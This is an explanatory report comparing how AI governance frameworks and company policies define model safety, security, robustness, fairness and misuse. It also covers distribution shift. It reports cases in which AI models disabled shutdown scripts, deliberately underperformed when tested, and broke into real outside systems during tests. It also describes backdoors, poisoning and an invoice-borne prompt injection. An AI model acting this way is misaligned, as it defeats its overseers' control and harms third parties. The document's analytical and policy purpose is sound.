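# How AI governance frameworks define model safety and security: robustness, fairness, interpretability and misuse

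## What AI governance frameworks are and the concepts they use

An AI governance framework is a law, technical standard, official guideline or company policy that sets out how people who build or use artificial intelligence should manage its risks. Most frameworks now in use are recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards, published its framework in 2023, and AI companies began publishing policies on the most severe risks that September. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, and a Chinese standards committee issued the first version of a national framework. These frameworks differ considerably in their requirements and in the consequences of ignoring them, but they share a small technical vocabulary.

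### Models, weights and systems

A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs and whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules a programmer wrote. For example, a bank deciding which loan applications to accept could write the rules by hand, such as refusing anyone who has missed two payments. To produce a model instead, it could collect the records of 100,000 past loans, each with some facts about the borrower and whether they repaid, and have a computer find the pattern linking those facts to repayment.

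To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the model uses only two facts about an applicant: *d*, the applicant's debts as a share of yearly income, and *m*, the number of missed payments on file. It computes

z = −3 + 4d + 0.8m

and converts the result into an estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Someone who owes a quarter of a year's income and has a clean file gets z = −2, which is a risk of about 12 per cent. Someone who owes half a year's income and has missed one payment gets z = −0.2, or about 45 per cent.

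The numbers −3, 4 and 0.8 are the model's weights, which were set by training, not by anyone at the bank. In training, the computer starts with arbitrary weights, estimates the risk for past loans, compares its estimates with what happened, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. Companies train the language models behind chatbots in broadly the same way, but with text instead of loan records and billions of weights instead of three. With that many weights, nobody can tell by looking at them why the model produced a particular output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, which makes them a target for theft.

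The bank's model turns applicants down only as part of an AI system, which combines the model with the software and people around it. The bank's system includes an online form, software that fetches the applicant's credit file, a cutoff (for example, rejecting everyone whose estimated risk is above 20 per cent) and a clerk who handles complaints. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) uses the term "AI system" for any machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates "outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions", with varying degrees of autonomy. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* describes a model as a component that an AI system builds from its inputs and then uses to formulate options.

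Whether a rule covers models or systems matters in practice. If the bank lowers its cutoff to 10 per cent, the applicant with the clean file loses her loan even though the model's weights have not changed. A rule that covers only models would not apply to the new cutoff.

### How the loan model can go wrong

The bank's records come from years of low interest rates and steady employment. When rates rise, the default rate among people who owe a quarter of their income goes from 12 to 25 per cent. The model still predicts 12 per cent because its weights haven't changed since training, so the bank keeps lending at a loss. NIST gives changing data as one reason the risks of AI differ from those of ordinary software, because the changes can be large and unexpected, and their effects on the system can be hard to understand.

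An applicant can also manipulate the input while the economy stays the same. The man with the 45 per cent estimate learns that debts count heavily, so he has a cousin take over most of his debts for a month. On paper he now owes a fifth of his income instead of half. His estimate falls to just under 20 per cent and he gets the loan, although his ability to repay it hasn't changed.

A third problem is in the files themselves. Suppose that for years branch staff waived late payments by customers they knew but recorded those of recent immigrants. Two applicants each owe a quarter of their income, and each once paid a bill late. The one the staff knew has a clean file, receives an estimate of 12 per cent and gets the loan. The other, a recent immigrant, has a missed payment on file, receives an estimate of 23 per cent and is refused. Their estimates differ because staff recorded late payments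 unequally, even though the formula contains nothing about immigration.

The refused applicant will want to know why. A clerk using this formula could tell him that the missed payment added 11 points to his estimate and that he would have passed without it. A bank cannot work that out by inspecting a model with thousands of inputs and millions of weights. If it can tell him only that his application was refused by computer, he has no specific reason to dispute, and the faulty record stays on file.

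Now suppose a fraudster copies the model's weights and runs it on a stolen customer list to find the people closest to financial trouble and sell them fake debt relief. The model's estimates are accurate, which makes them useful to the fraudster.

Some frameworks put this last case in a different category from the rest. In China, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application. It counts poor explainability, bias, weak robustness and adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to mislead a model) as inherent risks, and criminal use as an application risk. The two categories also tend to need different remedies. A bank can retrain an outdated model or correct biased data, but retraining does not stop the fraudster, who would benefit from a more accurate model.

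### Who writes the frameworks and what force they have

The EU AI Act is binding law in every member state, though its duties take effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, and places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. High-risk systems include those that assess whether a person is creditworthy, so a European bank that uses a model to assess loan applicants has to meet the requirements or risk a fine.

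A law of this kind is usually general, and the detail tends to be in technical standards, which are specifications that expert committees agree on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage AI. CEN and CENELEC write standards at the European level. Standards are not binding in themselves, but customers write them into contracts, and once the EU has formally cited a European standard under the Act, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

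National guidance has even less force. Congress directed NIST to produce its framework in a 2020 law, but using it is voluntary, and NIST designed it to fit organisations of any size in any sector. One half describes the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, and the other sets out four functions: "govern, map, measure, and manage". For the bank, these would mean settling who answers for the loan model, working out whom it affects and how, testing it, and acting on the results. NIST is now revising the text. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A voluntary framework can evidently change when the government does, and this change is closely related to fairness.

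China's framework is not binding either. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 in September 2025. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Contributors included research labs, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to NIST's framework but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster. Some evidence supports this. Four months after version 1.0 appeared, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. But labelling is closely tied to the control of information,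 which Sheehan and Singer identify as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, so standards on robustness or explainability may well progress more slowly.

Company policies are the remaining kind. A company writes its own policy, decides whether it has kept to it, and can amend it. On its own, such a policy has almost no force beyond the pressure that customers, staff and the press can apply. But legislators have begun to attach legal duties to these policies. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer of the most capable models must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, though the company still chooses most of the content.

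### Two kinds of company policy

Companies use the word "framework" for policies with different purposes. A responsible AI standard covers a company's AI products in general and usually deals with fairness, transparency and reliability. Despite the name, it is an internal policy, not a standard issued by a body such as ISO or CEN. A well-known example is Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which would apply if Microsoft sold the bank its loan model.

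A frontier safety framework deals only with severe risks from a company's most capable models. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, would not cover a loan model. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework, and four more have since joined them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

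Most of the twelve policies work the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which it must add protection. It tests its models during development, and when one approaches the threshold, it guards the weights more closely against theft and restricts what users can get the model to do. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

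Frontier AI safety policies agree more on protective measures than on what happens if those measures fall short. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that all twelve policies describe measures to stop users from exploiting dangerous capabilities, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

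The two kinds of policy overlap somewhat. Cohere's framework covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's lists unlawful discrimination at scale among its risks. Going by titles alone, a reader would expect to find both in a responsible AI standard.

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Since autumn 2026, many US government documents have used "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". President Trump directed federal agencies to make this change in an executive order signed on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The change is only in wording. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not rewrite older regulations or contracts. However, the order also gave the president's science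 and technology assistant 60 days to propose legislation on a federal definition, so the two terms may yet acquire different legal meanings.

The new usage can cause confusion because researchers and AI companies already use "superintelligence", usually to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Under the order, the bank's loan system with its three weights also counts as super intelligence. Government usage also varies. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on pages of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

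NIST's general topic page is now titled *Super intelligence*, but the AI Risk Management Framework listed on it keeps its old name. NIST's centre for testing advanced models has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its publications carry the name it had at the time, so CAISI and CAISSI are the same body. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models jointly with it, is a separate body.

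NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026), in which the centre requests public comment on draft guidance, is an example of the new style. "Uplift" usually means how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person could use. "SI-driven" means only that the model is an AI.

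## How frameworks define model safety and security

In everyday English, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from people who intend harm. AI governance frameworks start from roughly this distinction but draw the line in different places, and some also count fairness, truthfulness or the supply of computer chips as part of safety or security. A company's claim that its model is safe may therefore be broad or very narrow, depending on whose definition the company uses.

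### NIST's seven characteristics

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of NIST's framework that contains the definitions, treats safety as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The others are validity and reliability, meaning that a system does its intended job and keeps doing it; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST puts validity and reliability at the base because the others depend on them; for example, securing a loan model does little good if its estimates are wrong.

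NIST defines a safe system as one that does not "under defined conditions" endanger human life, health, property or the environment. It took this wording from an international technical specification. A system can therefore cause harm outside the defined conditions and still meet the definition. Suppose a bank specified that its loan model was for periods of low interest rates. If rates rose and some borrowers lost their homes after defaulting on loans the model had approved, the system could still count as safe.

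NIST places robustness under validity and reliability, and defines it as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances. It adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability, terms taken from computer security, by preventing unauthorised access and use. A fraudster who copies the loan model's weights breaches its confidentiality. A clerk who secretly lowers the weight on missed payments breaches its integrity, and a rival who floods the online form until nobody can apply breaches its availability. Resilience means withstanding an unexpected event, or at least failing gracefully. NIST treats it as part of security, which also covers avoiding, responding to and recovering from attacks. The common security concerns NIST lists are adversarial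 examples (inputs altered to mislead a model), data poisoning (planting material in training data to change how the model behaves) and the theft of models or training data.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. The applicant who moved his debts to a cousin was entitled to fill in the form, so he gained no unauthorised access, but what he did resembles an adversarial example. NIST acknowledges some overlap by relating resilience to robustness, and it extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" of a model or its data. The seven characteristics mention misuse only there, and none of them specifically covers a fraudster who does harm with a model that works as its makers intended.

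NIST uses "explainability" to mean how a system reached an output and "interpretability" to mean what the output means to the person using it. Fairness covers equality and equity, and requires more than removing bias. A lending system could treat every ethnic group alike and still be unfair if blind customers cannot use its application form.

NIST does not expect any system to score highly on everything. One trade-off it gives as an example is between accuracy and interpretability. The bank could predict defaults more accurately with a much larger model, but it would have to give up its clear explanations for refusals. Another trade-off arises when data are sparse. A bank that blurs its records to protect customers' privacy loses some accuracy, and if the loss falls mainly on a small group with few records, the system becomes less fair.

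Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST holds that resolving it depends on the values at stake, and asks only that an organisation's choice be transparent and justifiable. This is sensible for a framework meant to fit every sector, but two banks could follow it faithfully and make opposite decisions about the same model. An outsider therefore learns little about how a model behaves from an organisation's statement that it follows NIST.

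### China's six model risks

China's standards committee TC260 approached the matter from the other end and listed what can go wrong. In version 1.0 of its framework, from 2024, TC260 named six risks that come from models and algorithms:

- **Explainability.** The inner workings of a model are opaque, so people cannot quickly correct a faulty output or trace who is accountable for it.
- **Bias and discrimination.** Designers' preferences or poor data lead to discriminatory results, for example by ethnicity, religion, nationality or region.
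- **Robustness.** Changing conditions or malicious interference reduce performance and cause wrong decisions.
- **Stealing and tampering.** Attackers extract or alter a model's parameters, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.
- **Unreliable output.** A model presents untrue or unreasonable content as fact, which researchers call hallucination.
- **Adversarial attack.** Someone crafts inputs that mislead the model.

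The six risks cover much the same ground as NIST's characteristics, stated as failures rather than qualities. TC260 gave much less detail on remedies. In the section answering these risks, it offered two measures: developers should keep improving explainability, and they should adopt secure development standards that remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible and strengthen robustness. It returned to tampering and untruthful output under applications, also in about a line each. It set no minimum level of robustness or fairness.

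For the framework's English title, the translator chose "safety" for the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security. The committee's full name contains the same word, but its official English version there is "cybersecurity". DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a news item on the release, uses both translations for the framework, with "safety" in its headline and "Security" in its summary.

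This affects which risks a framework lists. TC260 included among the inherent risks of AI the possibility that certain countries use export restrictions to cut off the supply of chips and software. Few English speakers would call that an AI safety risk, but it clearly falls under national *anquan*. A Chinese and an American official who both say they take AI safety seriously may therefore have quite different risks in mind.

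### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

TC260 has updated its framework every September since. The 2025 edition kept the inherent and application risks and added a third category for AI's wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. It also introduced five risk grades. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists them as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An assessor chooses the grade based on how people apply the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A three-weight loan formula would rate low on intelligence but high on breadth of use if a national bank applied it to every applicant in the country. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 left regulators in each sector to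 adapt it.

The 2025 edition said much more about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks. One risk is that a defect in an open model spreads to every product that other companies build on it. Another is that criminals can more easily train their own "malicious models". Version 1.0 had already covered part of the first risk by listing the transmission of flaws from a reused model. The only remedy the 2025 edition proposed was that developers should better assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer consider unsatisfying.

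On weapons, too, version 2.0 mostly changed the emphasis. Version 1.0 had already noted that AI could reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and had called for keeping sensitive material about them out of training data. Version 2.0 repeated that call and gave a fuller warning that terrorists might obtain knowledge of such weapons through AI.

The three editions differ most on loss of control. In 2024, TC260 placed it last among the ethical risks, after social prejudice and challenges to the traditional social order, under a heading about AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future". The entry covered systems that copy themselves, become self-aware and try to seize power. In 2025, the committee added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The first was human control, under which people keep the final decision at critical stages. According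 to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary for the internet regulator that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap".

TC260 released the current edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. It rearranges the original six risks. Explainability, bias and robustness remain together as risks of algorithms. The risks of models include hallucination and a single entry that now covers adversarial inputs, altered weights and backdoors. The theft of weights has moved to a section on computing facilities.

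Two model risks are new to the list. One is unreliable safety mechanisms, which TC260 sees as a problem for both closed and open models. A single company sets the safety rules for a closed model, outsiders have difficulty auditing them, and users cannot adjust them. Anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards of an open model, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

The other new entry is behaviour that departs from expectations. TC260 says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box in the text gives cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script and carried on with their task. Some recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Others exploited flaws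 in the test environment and broke into real systems outside it to raise their scores.

In two years, TC260 went from treating this risk as a future ethical concern to listing it as a defect of existing models, a few lines below hallucination. The framework is still not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products.

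### Two meanings of safety in EU law

The EU AI Act contains two quite separate conceptions of a safe model, for two different groups of companies.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as the bank's, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. To be robust, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup plans can help achieve this.

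Providers of systems that keep learning after they reach the market must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later training. For example, if a bank retrains its lending model only on loans it approved, it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an early mistake about recent immigrants can persist for years.

Article 15's cybersecurity provisions require systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists attacks specific to AI: poisoning the training data, poisoning a ready-made component, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and exploiting flaws in the model.

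Article 15 addresses fairness only in its rule on feedback and does not address interpretability. Elsewhere in the Act, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, and Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Comparing NIST's list with Article 15 alone would wrongly suggest that the Act omits half of the list.

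The other conception applies to companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models. The Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that every such company must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

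A single product can fall under both. Suppose the bank replaced its formula with an assessment tool built on a large language model. The tool's supplier would have to show under Article 15 that it estimates repayment accurately and withstands tampering. The language model's developer would have to show that the model does not help anyone make a nerve agent. Meeting one requirement is almost no evidence of meeting the other.

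### International principles and a national example

The best-known international text, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is much shorter. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. One principle covers robustness, security and safety together. Under it, AI systems should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. The principle does not define the three terms separately, which may have made it easier for dozens of governments to accept. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Other OECD principles cover fairness and explainability.

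National frameworks often follow this pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, along with instruments from Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. India's guidelines set out seven principles, including fairness and equity, a requirement that systems be "understandable by design", and a combined principle of safety, resilience and sustainability. The combined principle covers environmental cost as well as safety, whereas NIST would count energy use as a safety matter only to the extent that it endangered the environment.

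### Company policies

Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard is much like a government framework. Its six headings are reliability and safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, inclusiveness, and privacy and security. Its three fairness goals are that a product should work equally well for different groups, should not deepen disparities when it allocates resources or opportunities, and should avoid output that stereotypes or demeans people. The second goal would apply directly to a loan model. The standard also requires that people who use a system's output to make decisions be able to understand that output.

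The frontier safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have a different subject. Google DeepMind built its framework around capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version that covers more kinds of risk. Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks* reports two additions: a level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and procedures for models that might override their operators or resist shutdown. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the next update, in April 2026, merged the risks of misaligned models with those of automating AI research and tightened a security standard, but the framework still relies on the company's own judgement,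 with little outside accountability.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, set thresholds for helping with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research.

None of these policies sets a threshold for unfair treatment or for a model whose decisions nobody can explain. If OpenAI's model rejected every loan applicant from one district, that would not trigger anything in the Preparedness Framework. The omission is deliberate, since the companies cover such matters in other policies, but it gives "safety framework" an unusual meaning. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, points out that tests under these policies look for dangerous abilities that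 developers hope not to find, and do not verify that a model is safe or reliable. A model can pass because it is too weak to be dangerous, so a very unreliable model might pass easily.

Chinese companies are hard to place in this comparison. None of the twelve companies known to have published a frontier framework by December 2025 was Chinese, although the Beijing developer Zhipu AI had signed the Seoul promise to publish one.

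### Actions that nobody instructed

Most of these definitions assume that harm starts with a fault in the model or with a person who attacks or misuses it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a kind of event that fits neither description. The US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published it in October 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. An agent is a system that acts on its own towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

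The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must set the scope of the task or secure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. An event can count as an incident even if it harms nobody outside the organisation. The agencies call an event a near-miss if no incident took place but one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

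The point about instructions distinguishes cases that look identical from outside. Suppose a bank's account-reconciliation agent transfers £50,000 to an outside company. If a dishonest employee told it to, the transfer is misuse. If a fraudster hid the instruction in an invoice that the agent read, it is an attack, and the agencies count the action as instructed because an adversary directed it. They also count the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed. The transfer itself is a control incident only if the agent moved the money on its own initiative, perhaps because this made the totals balance.

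NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents, which originate with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target an information system. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without authorisation. But an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or spends money without permission can cause a control incident without breaching computer security.

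The guidance followed a series of disclosures by AI companies. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

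Although the testers had told the models to hack something, the reference to implicit rules seems to make these actions uninstructed, because someone who gives an agent a simulated target has implicitly excluded real ones. It is harder to establish whether the models understood that. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. This counts against the most innocent explanation, that the model did not know its target was real.

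### How far the frameworks agree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that several regional and interregional frameworks set out shared expectations, but that companies' frontier frameworks vary substantially. Comparing the texts supports both findings.

| Framework | Robustness | Attack | Fairness | Interpretability | Misuse | Uninstructed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
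| NIST, 2023 (voluntary) | Part of validity and reliability | Part of security | Separate characteristic | Separate characteristic | Brief mention under resilience | Advice on human intervention and shutdown |
| TC260, version 3.0 (voluntary) | Algorithm risk | Model and data risk | Algorithm risk | Algorithm risk, as explainability | Application risk | Model risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding) | Article 15 | Article 15 | Bias checks on data, Article 10 | Article 13 | Foreseeable misuse, Article 9 | Human oversight, Article 14 |
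| EU code, most capable models (voluntary route to compliance) | Not a named risk | Protection of the model against theft | Only through fundamental rights | Not a named risk | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Loss of control |
| OECD principles (voluntary) | Shared principle with security and safety | Same principle | Separate principle | Separate principle, as explainability | Foreseeable misuse | Ability to override or retire a system |
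| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, 2022 (company policy) | Reliability and safety goals | Privacy and security goals | Three goals | Goal for people making decisions | Part of impact assessment | No separate goal |
| Google DeepMind's frontier framework, 2026 (company policy) | No threshold | Security levels for weights | No threshold | No threshold | Capability levels | Misalignment risks |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026 (voluntary) | Outside its scope | Not in itself a control incident | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Not in itself a control incident | Main subject |

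A practical test of whether two frameworks share requirements, and not just terms, is whether the same work would satisfy both. For attacks it often would, because NIST, TC260 and Article 15 of the EU AI Act list almost the same threats: adversarial examples, poisoned data, and theft of or tampering with the model. A bank that tested its loan model against all of these could use the results in the US, China and the EU, although it could face a fine for having no results only in the EU.

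The three texts agree nearly as closely on robustness for ordinary systems. Testing the loan model on records from years of high interest rates would be relevant to all three. But none sets a pass mark, so the bank could not be sure it had done enough to satisfy any of them. Frontier developers often use "robustness" to mean that a model's safeguards hold up against users who try to get around them, which the bank's test would not assess.

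The frameworks all use the word "fairness" but mostly mean different things by it. NIST ties it to equality and equity, Microsoft divides it into three kinds of harm, and the EU Act addresses it largely through checks on data. TC260 published a separate guideline in May 2026 that covers algorithmic bias, unfair pricing and the protection of children, the elderly and people with disabilities. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* explains that this guideline ranks national interest and social order above individual well-being. NIST's account of fairness has no such ranking. A company could therefore follow one of these two texts and fall short of the other, particularly where equal treatment of a minority conflicted with an official view of social order.

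The frameworks differ on whom interpretability should serve. TC260 mainly aims to let engineers and officials trace faults and assign responsibility. NIST aims to help users understand what a system's output means, while Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that the organisation using the system be able to interpret its output. A detailed technical log might satisfy TC260 without helping a rejected applicant understand the decision.

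On misuse, the frontier frameworks and the EU code both require companies to test for many of the same dangerous abilities. NIST's 2023 text barely covers misuse. In the newest category, uninstructed action, similar concerns can still produce incident counts that aren't comparable between countries. Version 3.0 of China's framework has an entry for agents that stray from their task, whether because of design limits, changed surroundings or malicious interference. Under the US definition, an event involving malicious interference is a control incident only if the agent also did something that no one had directed. If a hidden instruction in an invoice led a bank's agent to send money abroad, a Chinese assessor could record it together with the agent's own errors, but an American one would have to record it as something else.

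## Keeping performance when real conditions differ from training

A model is trained on one set of cases and then used on another. NIST, TC260 and the EU all expect it to keep working when the two sets differ, a problem researchers call distribution shift. The right remedy depends on what has changed, and some notation helps distinguish the possibilities.

### Three kinds of shift

A model uses inputs, *x*, to predict an outcome, or label, *y*. For the bank's loan model, x is an applicant's debts and missed payments, and y is whether the applicant defaults. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination of inputs and outcome in the training data, and q(x, y) gives the same for live data. Distribution shift means that p(x, y) ≠ q(x, y).

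Any joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The first version combines how common each kind of applicant is, p(x), with the default rate among applicants of that kind, p(y | x). The second combines the overall default rate, p(y), with what defaulters and repayers look like, p(x | y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three types of shift according to which part changes and which stays fixed.

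In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. If a bank advertises to recent graduates, it will get more loan applicants who owe half a year's income, but each of them may be as likely to repay as similar applicants were before. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. The categories are the same, but the training data included no cartoons.

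In prior probability shift, or label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes but the features that accompany each outcome stay the same. Suppose 80 per cent of infected people have a fever, against 10 per cent of healthy people. When 1 per cent of the population is infected, someone with a fever has about a 7 per cent chance of being infected. In an outbreak that infects 20 per cent, the chance is 67 per cent. A model trained before the outbreak will badly underestimate the risk, though anyone who knows the new infection rate can correct its estimates with arithmetic.

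In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as it did for the bank when interest rates rose and borrowers with the same debts began to default more often. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation. An extreme case in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) shows why. If every correct answer in a yes-or-no task is reversed, a model that was always right becomes always wrong, even though its inputs have not changed.

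Real changes often combine more than one type of shift. A recession, for example, affects both who applies for loans and who repays them. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out that without some assumption about the type of shift, nobody can meaningfully predict live outcomes from training data. Every remedy therefore relies on some aspect of the data staying the same.

### What the frameworks ask for

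NIST's definition of robustness, which it also calls generalizability, includes uses that nobody initially anticipated. For testing, though, it recommends measuring accuracy on data that represent the expected conditions of use. It also advises organisations to keep testing or monitoring systems after release, and to have people intervene where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. NIST acknowledges that accuracy and robustness can conflict.

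The EU AI Act's rules on consistent performance and feedback loops (*Article 15*) will apply to systems such as the bank's from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Act sets no minimum score for robustness, and standards may not supply one either. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that standard-setters may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It expects them instead to help providers choose measures that suit a system's intended use and risks, and to have providers state the conditions under which they tested it.

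American bank supervisors cover the subject in two documents. Conventional loan models come under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators in April 2026. It describes testing a model on a period outside its training data, comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, and monitoring it as clients and markets change. A model that has deteriorated may need adjusting or rebuilding. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents.

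Those are the main subject of *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued on 4 November 2026. The OCC wrote it to help examiners assess how banks use AI. It bases how strict controls should be on the possible consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

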